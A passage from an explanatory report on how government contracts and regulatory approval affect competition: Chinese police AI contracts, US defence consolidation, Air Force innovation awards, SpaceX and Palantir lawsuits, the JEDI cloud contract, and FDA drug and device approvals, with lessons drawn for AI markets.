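2. Subtract the growth that was common to all the firms at that date, because the whole industry was booming.
3. Do the same for firms with data-scarce contracts, and subtract their result from the result for firms with data-rich ones.

The third subtraction removes whatever comes with every police contract. The remainder is the effect of the extra data, as long as the two kinds of contract don't differ in some other way that matters. In a single equation:

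y_it = Σ_T β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ_T β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i had released by half-year t. T_it marks the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and Data_i is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. γ_i accounts for permanent differences between firms, α_t accounts for anything that affected all firms at once, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The β2 terms trace the growth of firms with data-scarce contracts. The β1 terms, the study's main estimates, give the additional growth of firms with data-rich contracts.

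| Time since first police contract | Extra commercial products, data-scarce | Extra commercial products, data-rich | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of about 20% over the pre-contract level. Firms with data-rich contracts also released about 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not displace the commercial work.

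Only the last column is good evidence of cause and effect. The data-scarce column may include growth that would have happened without a contract, since the winning firms may already have been about to expand. On these figures, the extra data account for about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

Beraja and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap:

- **Money.** Data-rich contracts might simply have been bigger, or have come from richer places. Controlling for the value of the contract, local income per person and the tasks in the contract did not affect the estimate.
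- **Reputation.** A contract with a well-equipped police force might impress customers more. They therefore looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, so that buyers had less to learn from a new one. The gap was still there.
- **Connections.** Removing contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, the most politically important cities, made no difference. Neither did removing contracts from a firm's home province.
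- **Stronger firms.** Winners of data-rich contracts were older and better funded, with average capital of $35m against $20m. But the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts, and the result survived controls for firms' age, funding and past output.

These checks cannot rule out that money and reputation help firms that win contracts, because the third subtraction removes any benefit, however large, that comes equally with every police contract.

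Sorting software by customer is a weak point. When Beraja and colleagues tested the model on products they had labelled themselves, it identified the customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Since government software also increased, some of the apparent rise in commercial software could be misclassified government products. Misclassification probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because they left ambiguous products out of the commercial count and the result did not change when they required the model to be more confident. They also had no figures for profits, and the number of products is weak evidence of how many customers the firms won.

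### Would government data help a general-purpose model?

The Chinese firms had no good substitute for police video. Frontier developers train on enormous collections of text, images and code, and many also have large numbers of private users. An ordinary agency's letters and spreadsheets would add little to the data they already have.

Government customers often forbid developers from training on their data. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. Beraja and colleagues note that a firm may still benefit when the law limits data sharing, because it may be able to reuse an algorithm it trained on the data, but a ban on training prevents this.

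A developer that may not train on an agency's data would still gain experience from the contract, but it would probably benefit much less than the Chinese firms did. After data-rich contracts, those firms also released more software for storing and moving data, which suggests that they had learned to handle it better. But when Beraja and colleagues controlled for firms' potential to benefit from this kind of learning, their estimate of the gain barely changed, so most of it seems to have come from the data themselves.

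The Chinese result would be a better guide where a government holds records that nobody else has. Beraja and colleagues suggest health and satellite data as examples, and mention a contract for AI medical services between Amazon and Britain's National Health Service. If a health ministry let only one developer train on patient records, that developer could gain a lead in medical AI that its rivals would find hard to close. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to particular firms could discourage new ones from entering the market.

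### Winners can grow without the market concentrating

None of these studies measured market concentration before and after a contract. They compared winners with similar firms that did not win, or had not won yet, and winners can pull ahead of those firms even while the market becomes less concentrated.

A firm that wins a government contract grows, but whether it pulls ahead of its rivals depends on which firm it is. In the earlier example, four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, giving an HHI of 3,000. If the government makes a new purchase equal to 2% of the market and private buyers carry on as before, the HHI falls to about 2,926 if the smallest firm gets the order and rises to about 3,041 if the largest does.

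Evidence that contracts help young and small firms most suggests that spreading contracts among these firms would make a market less concentrated. If an established leader wins instead, the contract may do little for the leader, and the bigger effect may be that a smaller firm misses the chance to grow.

Rivals don't necessarily shrink when a competitor wins, either. IDB describes a study in which João Galindo da Fonseca and Rogério Santarrosa used the same Brazilian auctions to follow firms in the winner's industry and area. Winners raised employment by about 2% over two years. Their rivals' employment barely changed, but their rivals' wages rose by 0.15% to 0.23% because those firms had to pay more to keep their staff. The wage increase was larger where the winner employed much of the local workforce. AI developers compete for a small pool of specialised researchers, so a large award could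 raise rivals' costs in the same way, but this is a guess.

When firms compete for government contracts, one firm's extra wins are another firm's losses. In Brazil, a lucky win gave a firm an advantage over equally good competitors, which suggests some protection for the firm chosen first, though the advantage shrank within a year. The winner of a close auction had a success rate in new auctions 1.5 percentage points above the runner-up's after three months and 0.7 points above it after a year.

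Recent work on AI firms concerns investment rather than purchasing. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese government funds invested in firms that looked weaker than those private funds chose, yet the government-backed firms grew faster. Private funds often invested after the government did. Of the AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71% got government money first, according to the Stanford SCCEI research brief *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Government backing seems to have helped lesser-known firms attract private money, though small firms often grow quickly from a low base and the officials may simply have chosen well.

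Government customers may also make a firm less inventive. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) found that firms in Germany with more exposure to public procurement were slightly less likely to introduce products that were new to the market, and earned slightly more from existing products. This is a correlation, and firms with few new ideas may be more likely to seek government work. If procurement is the cause, a contract could raise a firm's income while giving its rivals a chance to overtake it technically.

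US federal AI contracting has moved towards large firms. Small companies, many of them near military bases, dominated it in Denford and colleagues' data, which run to early 2022. Large contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir then arrived, and by 2026 big established vendors held most of the contract value, even though about 34% of the contracts were reserved for small businesses. The small firms lost their lead to these later entrants, so government purchasing became concentrated without the early winners pulling ahead.

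## What has defence buying done to the number of suppliers?

The US military is almost the only American customer for submarines and fighter jets, and the number of companies that can supply them has fallen sharply. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) found that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that hold the main contracts for large systems, fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The department also counted the US suppliers of particular weapons, and most of the decline in those counts came before 1998.

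| Type of weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles (rockets) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The fall from 51 to five left the market for big weapons much more concentrated than defence purchasing as a whole. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculated that the five largest contractors received 21.7% of Pentagon contract spending in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. The rest went to thousands of other firms, many selling things like fuel, construction and office support.

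### Why the contractors merged

A popular explanation for the shrinking number of defence suppliers starts with a 1993 dinner, where Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of 20 to 25 defence companies that the post-Cold War budget could not support them all. He encouraged them to merge and offered to reimburse part of the cost of restructuring. Norman Augustine, a guest who ran Martin Marietta, called the evening the Last Supper.

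Margaret Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, argues in *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) that the dinner gets too much of the blame, because the industry was shrinking well before it. Between 1982 and 1987 the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007, even though military spending was rising for most of that time. Most of these companies must have been small parts makers rather than prime contractors. Foreign competitors were taking their civilian customers, which left the survivors more dependent on the Pentagon. The military's share of US aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985.

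Spending then fell by 17% under President George H. W. Bush, and Congress cut it by almost 8% more in the first Clinton budget. Firms that had come to depend on military orders had few other customers. Mullins cites a study by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's explicit approval. Another study, by Nayantara Hensel, found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked military spending.

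Other evidence suggests that budgets played a larger role. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 study that found defence mergers averaged $10bn to $11bn a year when spending was falling, and $4.5bn a year during the nine years of growth after 2001.

The Pentagon's encouragement probably sped up consolidation. Military spending started to fall in the mid-1980s, but the five largest contractors' share stayed roughly constant until 1994, the year after the 1993 dinner, when it began to climb. Many other US industries were consolidating then too, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the encouragement had an effect. But officials could stop mergers, as the Justice Department did in 1998 when, with the Pentagon's support, it blocked one between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

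The way the Pentagon buys also drives firms out. A major weapon takes years to go from first requirement to full production, and there may be no similar project for a long time after that. A company that loses the competition has to pay its designers and keep its factory open until the next one, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that some leave the market instead. The winner often keeps the technical data needed to repair or upgrade the weapon, so other firms cannot bid for that work. The department calls this problem "vendor-lock".

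It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Shrinking demand, dependence on one customer and long gaps between contracts would probably have reduced the number of suppliers anyway. The government's approval of the mergers sped up the decline and perhaps made it larger.

### What fewer bidders did to the contracts

Carril and Duggan studied four big mergers of the 1990s: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defence business. They sorted Pentagon contracts from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets. A merger between two firms has very different effects in different markets, because the rise in the HHI depends on the firms' market shares, a and b:

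(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Before their merger, Lockheed supplied 21.6% of the Pentagon's guided missile purchases and Martin Marietta supplied 4.9%, so the merger should have raised the HHI, a measure of market concentration, by about 210 points in that market. In the market for guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7% and Lockheed 0.02%, so the expected rise was less than one point.

Carril and Duggan used these expected rises to predict each market's concentration, and then estimated how concentration affected the contracts:

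Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β · HHI_it + ε_it

Y_it is an outcome in market i and year t, such as the share of money awarded without competition. As in the study of Chinese police contracts, α_i accounts for permanent differences between markets, λ_t accounts for changes over time that all markets share, and ε_it is the error term. Using the expected rise in the HHI excludes changes that have other causes, such as one firm inventing a better product.

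If two firms with 10% of a market each merged, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would rise by 200 points. On Carril and Duggan's estimates, that would raise the share of Pentagon money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The share awarded through cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee, would rise by about 5 points, from an average of 15%. Competition did not fall in the markets where the blocked merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have increased concentration, so the results probably don't just reflect firms merging where they expected easier contracts.

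Carril and Duggan found no evidence that greater market concentration led the government to pay more. Spending fell in the markets that became more concentrated, and officials modified fewer contracts after signing them. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programmes, costs at merged contractors were 1% to 2% higher than they would otherwise have been, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

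The evidence on prices and costs is weaker than the evidence on competition. Carril and Duggan could not see the price of each item, so lower total spending could mean that the Pentagon bought fewer items at higher prices. The estimate for major programmes is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% lower costs to 13% higher costs, and a 13% rise would be a large sum on a weapon that costs billions.

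They also had no good measure of quality. They note that a contractor with fewer rivals might cut back on field testing instead of raising its price. An AI developer with a secure government contract could do the same with safety testing, and its customers might not notice for a long time.

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation for the stable costs is that the government is a powerful buyer. Around 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue came from the US government, so the company could lose future programmes by overcharging on one. They did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, a private company buying from a concentrated AI market has little reason to expect the same stability, because few customers matter that much to a frontier developer.

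### An Air Force programme that let firms propose their own ideas

The Pentagon has also tried to bring in new firms, partly through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally published very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and firms competed to work on each one. In 2018 it added "open" topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

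*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and the Air Force funded the highest-ranked applications until the money ran out. Firms just below the cutoff were therefore very similar to firms just above it. It would have been hard for anyone to raise a favoured firm above the cutoff, because the budget determined where it fell and no evaluator controlled the total score.

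In simplified form, their model was:

Y_i = α_T + β₁ · Award_i + β₂ · (Award_i × Open_T) + rank controls + ε_i

Y_i records whether something happened to firm i after the decision, such as winning a new contract. α_T accounts for differences between topics, and the rank controls account for better applicants doing better whether or not they win. β₁ is the effect of winning a conventional award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For later Pentagon contracts outside the programme, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and β₂ was 20.0 points. Winning an open award therefore raised a firm's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

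| Outcome after the award | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None |
| At least one new patent | +8.9 points | Slightly negative, weakly significant |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | None |
| Another award from the small business programme | None | Positive, weakly significant |

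The open awards did this with less money. Each was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with about $150,000 for nine months for a conventional award.

Winning a conventional award mainly helped a firm win more awards from the same programme. The finding on repeat awards is only weakly significant, but it illustrates how a programme for small firms can develop its own incumbents. Officials have long worried about "SBIR mills", small firms that live on these awards without selling much to the military or anyone else. In 2019 only about 25% of the Pentagon's awards under the programme went to firms that had not won in the previous three years, compared with about 50% at the Energy Department.

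Open topics also attracted different firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. To check whether this explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied for conventional awards before applying for open ones. For these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 points, but the effect on venture capital was no longer significant after controlling for firms' size, age and technology. They also found that conventional topics with looser descriptions led to more patents than narrow ones. Both the way the Air Force wrote its topics and the kind of firms that applied seem to have mattered.

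The weapons maker Anduril is the programme's best-known success. It got its first federal contract through an open topic in 2019, and had won at least $756m in contracts by the end of 2023. In 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft. Anduril had venture capital and might have succeeded without the programme, so its success is much weaker evidence than the comparison with near-winners.

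The study shows that winners did better than similar firms that narrowly lost, but not that the total number of defence suppliers grew. Across the Pentagon, the number of prime contractors of all sizes was still declining between fiscal years 2015 and 2022, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*.

### How SpaceX and Palantir sued their way in

SpaceX wanted to enter a market that the Air Force had already narrowed. In the mid-1990s four companies competed to develop new rockets for military satellites. The Air Force cut the field to two in 1996, and in 1998 gave launch contracts to both Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In 2006, after a scandal over Boeing's use of Lockheed's confidential documents, the two firms combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). This left one supplier where there had been four potential ones ten years earlier,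 and the Air Force bought its launches from ULA without competition.

SpaceX's *Complaint* (2014), which opened its lawsuit, describes how the Air Force agreed in December 2013 to buy 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. Less than three weeks later, SpaceX made the last of the flights it needed to qualify, but the deal would still have shut it out of most military launches for years. SpaceX claimed that the Air Force had to budget about $400m for each ULA launch and that SpaceX could do the job for about $100m, though it was suing for the right to compete and had every reason to make ULA look expensive.

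ULA defended its contract by saying it was the only "government certified launch provider" to meet all the military's requirements, as reported in CBS News' *ULA defends 27-rocket 'block buy' contract*. SpaceX had expected to be certified within months of suing, but the Air Force missed that date and then another at the end of the year, according to Via Satellite (2015). When only the incumbent is certified, it is protected from competition until officials finish examining the next applicant, which has little control over how long that takes.

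The two sides settled in January 2015. The Air Force promised to finish the certification quickly and open more launches to competition, but kept its existing contract with ULA, according to SpaceRef's *United States and SpaceX Agree to Settlement*. The Air Force certified SpaceX that May. In August 2020 it chose SpaceX and ULA to share its next set of major launches. Foust (2020), in *Losers and (sore) winners*, wrote that SpaceX "would seem to have won that war".

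For practical purposes, the number of rocket suppliers went from two to one and back to two, but the Pentagon's table doesn't show this change. It lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin as two suppliers in 2020, though they had sold military launches through one company since 2006. It leaves out SpaceX, perhaps because the category covers "expendable" rockets and SpaceX reuses part of its rockets.

Palantir, which sells data analysis software, sued the Army in 2016. The Army wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate a new version of its main intelligence system, but Palantir believed its existing product could do much of the job. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they ask for bids. One day after Palantir sued, the Army formally declared that the system was not a commercial item. The judge was not persuaded and permanently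 barred the Army from awarding the contract, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018). An appeals court upheld the decision in September 2018 (Justia, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2018).

The ruling required the Army to consider commercial products seriously, but not to buy Palantir's. Federal News Network reported that by then the Army had replaced its plan with a series of smaller upgrades called "capability drops". In March 2019 it chose Palantir for the first of them. Palantir, an outsider in 2016, has since become one of the large contractors that dominate federal AI spending.

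Lawsuits are an unreliable way to open a market. When SpaceX challenged a different set of Air Force awards, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2019) dismissed its complaint and let the dispute move to a court in California. SpaceX and Palantir could also wait for a ruling because both had other customers. SpaceX was already launching for NASA and private companies. A small firm with one product and little cash might fail before it could win.

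### One cloud supplier or four

The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing from a single company led to years of litigation. Its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was worth up to $10bn over as long as ten years. Oracle sued over the decision to have only one winner, and lost. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, before Microsoft had delivered much under it.

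In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9bn contract that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share. The four companies compete for individual orders, so each has a reason to keep its prices down after the first award. Losing one order costs a company much less than losing JEDI would have, so it has less reason to sue.

All four winners were already among the largest cloud companies, so the change protected competition among them but did little for new firms. The Pentagon again chose four companies when it bought from frontier AI developers in 2025.

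### What puts AI companies off

Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them for a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite the way it buys. They wanted it to negotiate contracts, award them promptly, and let firms change the product as they learned what users needed. They disliked fixed requirements and complex rules that don't exist in the commercial market.

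Intellectual property is a harder problem because AI firms want to negotiate over who owns what they build, while the Pentagon wants enough data and rights to let another company take over the work later. It became locked in to weapons makers by giving these up. Making contracts more attractive to new AI firms could therefore make those firms harder to replace.

Bowne did this research between 2019 and 2023, before the Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers. Firms willing to discuss defence contracts may also be more interested in them than other firms, and the survey can't show how many firms stayed away because of the rules. But the complaints about fixed requirements fit the Air Force results, in which firms did better when officials let them propose the solution.

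### How far AI resembles defence

Some features of the defence market do apply to AI. Development and switching costs are high in both, and a rival that has never worked with the military has to prove itself first. Officials can also restrict competition before anyone bids, by choosing to have a single winner, as in JEDI, or by setting requirements that only some firms can meet.

The biggest difference between defence and AI is how much suppliers depend on the government. Lockheed Martin gets most of its revenue from the US government, while federal AI contracts equal only a few percent of the leading developers' revenue. A weapons maker that loses a major contract may have to merge or close, but a frontier developer still has its private customers. Defence companies also consolidated while demand was shrinking, whereas demand for AI is growing very fast. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely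 to reduce the number of frontier developers just by buying from some and not others.

The history of defence buying is a better guide to companies that build AI mainly for the military, such as makers of targeting software or autonomous drones. They depend on one buyer, and some could disappear after losing a single contract competition.

This difference could also affect safety, because a company that gets most of its income from the Pentagon would find it very hard to refuse a use it thought dangerous. Anthropic was able to refuse in 2026 partly because most of its revenue came from elsewhere.

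## Does the first approval protect the firm that gets it?

Approval can affect competition much more than a contract does, because a company that loses a Pentagon contract can still look for other customers, while a company whose medicine has no approval cannot sell it to anyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and many medical devices may go on sale. Researchers have found that the FDA tends to review the first drug for a disease faster than later drugs, but tends to take longer to review the first device of a new type than the next one.

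### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Large drug companies have often done better than small ones under regulation. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective, not just safe, and one study found that small firms then cut back on new products more than large firms did. Another found that firms with more employees and more past applications got faster approvals. The traditional explanation is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued that we can discover what a regulation is for by seeing who gains from it.

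Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that this inference is unsafe, because a regulator that treats all firms alike can still favour the established ones. The agency in Carpenter's model cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a harmful drug damages that reputation, and a later recall doesn't repair it because the mistake is already public. But the agency also has reason not to delay, since patients press for new treatments.

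While the review continues, the agency adds up the harm it observes, x, over the time t, and combines this with what it expected beforehand:

estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

remaining uncertainty S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here m is the average danger of new drugs, s is how widely drugs vary around that average, and σ² is the amount of chance variation in the trials. The agency approves a drug when its estimated danger falls to a moving threshold:

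threshold = δA − value of waiting

If the agency knew a drug's true danger, it would approve the drug whenever the danger was below δA, where A is what the agency gains by approving it and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. While the agency is still unsure, it waits for a lower estimate, because another month of data might reveal a problem. The value of waiting rises with the remaining uncertainty.

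Large firms gain from this caution because the agency knows them better. In Carpenter's model, firms differ in how safe their products are, and the agency learns about a firm from each application it submits. Suppose drugs vary with s = 1, differences between firms add another 1 to the variance, and σ² is 1 per year of review. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the agency is ready to decide once its uncertainty falls to 0.5. For a firm it already knows thoroughly, the agency's uncertainty starts at 1 and the review takes 12 months. For an unknown firm, it starts at 2 and the review takes 18 months, even if the drug is just as safe.

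Carpenter shows that familiarity can help even a firm with a somewhat below-average reputation for safety, provided the reputation is not too bad. Such a firm may get a drug approved sooner than a newcomer whose drug had identical trial results. Large firms can also withstand delays, while a delay to its only product may ruin a start-up.

A different advantage goes to whoever arrives first. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying once they have a drug that helps them, so the agency gains less from each further approval. For the Nth drug for a disease:

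A_N = L · ψ · ρ · γ_N · (1 − γ_1)(1 − γ_2) … (1 − γ_(N−1)) · P

L is the number of patients, ψ is the number of people who lobby for each patient, ρ is the firm's political influence, and γ is the share of patients a drug cures. P reduces the payoff if other good drugs are likely to arrive soon.

Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug cures 40% of them. Approving it helps 40,000 people. A second drug that cures 50% is better, but only 60,000 people still need treatment, so it helps 30,000. If political influence and future drugs are the same in both cases, the agency gains less from approving the better drug and takes longer to approve it. The second drug would have to cure more than two-thirds of patients to be approved faster than the first, and if the first drug cured half or more, no later drug could be.

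Firms with political influence would gain still more, since ρ multiplies everything else. But the early entrant has an advantage even when ρ is the same for every firm, so fast reviews for established companies do not prove that those companies have captured the regulator.

Much depends on the assumption that patients who have a drug stop asking for a better one. This fits medicine fairly well, and Carpenter points out that AIDS patients angry about high drug prices protested at the New York Stock Exchange rather than at the FDA. It fits AI much less well, because many customers want the newest system even when they already have a good one. The model also takes the flow of applications as given, though firms would probably submit fewer products to a slow agency.

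### Evidence from US drug reviews

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) tested these ideas on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and eventually approved by the FDA. The later a drug came in the sequence for its disease, the longer its review took. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with an expected review 3.6 months longer. On a logarithmic scale, the step from first drug to second counts as much as the step from second to fourth, which is consistent with Carpenter's prediction that the gap between successive drugs is largest at the start.

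The pattern varied with the characteristics of the disease but very little with those of the firm, as would be expected if patients' demands were driving the agency. This counts against regulatory capture. The pattern became stronger after the 1962 law on proof of effectiveness and did not change after the 1992 law that introduced fees for drug reviews.

The study covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it can't show whether later entrants were also more likely to fail. A slower review of a later drug isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agency with limited staff might reasonably put the only treatment for a disease ahead of the sixth. But the delay still leaves the established drug alone or nearly alone on the market for some months longer.

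### The routes to market for a medical device

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as some kinds of ventilator tubing, generally only have to register their facilities. Most Class II devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, its *predicate device*. Class III covers the riskiest devices and new types whose risks nobody yet knows. These generally need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

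A new type of device may have no predicate even if it isn't very dangerous. Since 1997, its maker has been able to use the *De Novo* procedure to ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II. The maker must show that good practice is enough to keep the device safe and effective. Once the FDA grants the request, makers of similar devices can use the new one as their predicate.

| Route | What the maker has to show | Average FDA-related cost |
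|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a predicate | $24m |
| De Novo | That general rules and good practice can control the risks of a new type | No comparable estimate |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, from clinical evidence | $75m |

The costs come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). Companies answering such a survey have some interest in making regulation look expensive, but the gap between the two figures still suggests how much a predicate is worth.

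### The first device waits longer

The early-mover advantage in drugs doesn't carry over to medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34% longer in regulatory approval than the firms that followed them, a difference of 7.2 months. These figures imply that pioneers waited about 28 months and followers about 21. An earlier version, presented in 2014, covered approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compared the pioneer in each new category with its first follower.

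Stern considered whether the pioneers' devices were harder to judge because the technology was new, but found that novelty had little to do with the length of the review. Review times depended on whether the FDA had said how it would assess that kind of device. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% on average once the agency had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how officials would evaluate it.

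This explains much of the difference from drugs. A company with a new drug for a neglected disease faces a long and costly process, but both the company and the agency already know most of it. Devices are more varied, so the first applicant has more to settle with officials and later ones have more to copy. In the terms of Carpenter's model, the agency has learned something about the type of device as well as the firm, so later applicants have less uncertainty to overcome.

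Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The 2014 version put the loss at about 8% of the device's expected lifetime revenue.

Small firms seem to avoid being pioneers. In the 2014 version, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The delay is a plausible reason, since a large company can finance a longer wait from its other products. But small firms might also lack the money to invent a new type of device, and comparing pioneers with followers can't separate the two explanations.

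The pioneer may keep its lead. Suppose the first maker applies a year before the second. On Stern's averages, the first would get approval about 28 months after it applied and the second about 33 months after that same date, so the 12-month lead would shrink to about five months. With drugs, the second maker would fall further behind during the review.

### Easier approval brought in new firms

If approval protects the firms that already have it, making approval easier should bring in competitors. Rogers tested this using FDA decisions to move established device types into a lower class. The agency moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. It also moved many types from Class II to Class I, some because they had few reported injuries.

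Rogers compared each reclassified type with types that had a similar record beforehand, types used for similar ailments, and types that the FDA reclassified later. The groups followed similar trends before the changes. Manufacturers describe the timing of these decisions as unpredictable, which makes it less likely that firms were preparing for them.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
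|---|---|---|
| New firms entering | Up 600%, measured by FDA submissions | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No statistically significant change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Before the move to Class II, a device type attracted an average of only 0.1 new firms a year, so the estimated 600% rise means about seven new firms a decade instead of one. That is still a large change for a market with few suppliers. Established device makers also entered the reclassified types, but in smaller numbers than the new firms.

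After devices moved from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least FDA experience, compared with about 50% among the most experienced firms. Rogers checked whether 20 new makers of spinal implants were subsidiaries that large companies had set up to avoid liability. Only one was a subsidiary, and other companies bought just two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

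These figures differ from those in a widely read 2023 draft, in which Rogers reported a tenfold rise in new entry and a 40% fall in the prices of related procedures after the move from Class III to Class II. The price figure came from the claims of a single university hospital system. In the 2025 version, Rogers used insurance claims from employers' health plans across the country and found no clear price change after the move. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedures in those claims, so the new result is weak evidence that prices stayed the same, but there is no longer good evidence that they fell.

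The 32% fall after the move to Class I is firmer, but it also depends on how one matches devices to procedures. Rogers matched them with an AI model. When professional medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%, still statistically significant.

The improvement in safety after the move to Class I is surprising, since those devices no longer needed FDA clearance. Rogers attributes it to the threat of lawsuits. Companies could often defend themselves against injury claims by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. The largest firms, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit, improved safety most. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't improve.

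The age of the device type also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II tended to make serious events a larger share of reported problems if the type was less than about 30 years old, and a smaller share if it was older. For the move to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The thresholds are rough because there were so few device types, but it makes sense that age would matter, since doctors and engineers have found most of the ways a device can fail by the time it has been in use for decades.

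Rogers studied improvements to established products, and the FDA had picked types that looked safe for their class. No general-purpose AI model has a comparable record, which is a serious obstacle to applying the result to AI. The findings on entry are more likely to apply than those on safety, because the cost of approval kept inexperienced firms out regardless of the product's risks.

### What the tests were worth

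An approval process that keeps firms out may still be worth having if it gives buyers information they need. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured this for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. From 2004 to 2013, the European Union required makers to show that a stent performed safely, while the United States also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

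The US rules were a considerable barrier. American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, compared with 39 for European doctors. About 81% of the European products never reached the United States, and the rest arrived ten months later. The missing products made up 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so not all of them were minor.

FDA-approved stents had much more published evidence than stents available only in Europe. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients, and for 20% of those sold only in Europe, with an average of 280. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine months and, at an industry estimate of $1.6m a month, cost roughly $14m per product.

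To find out whether doctors valued that information, Grennan and Town looked at stents already on sale in Europe while their makers were running US trials. European doctors' use of these stents grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Use of stents without US trials showed neither change. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient got and how the patient fared.

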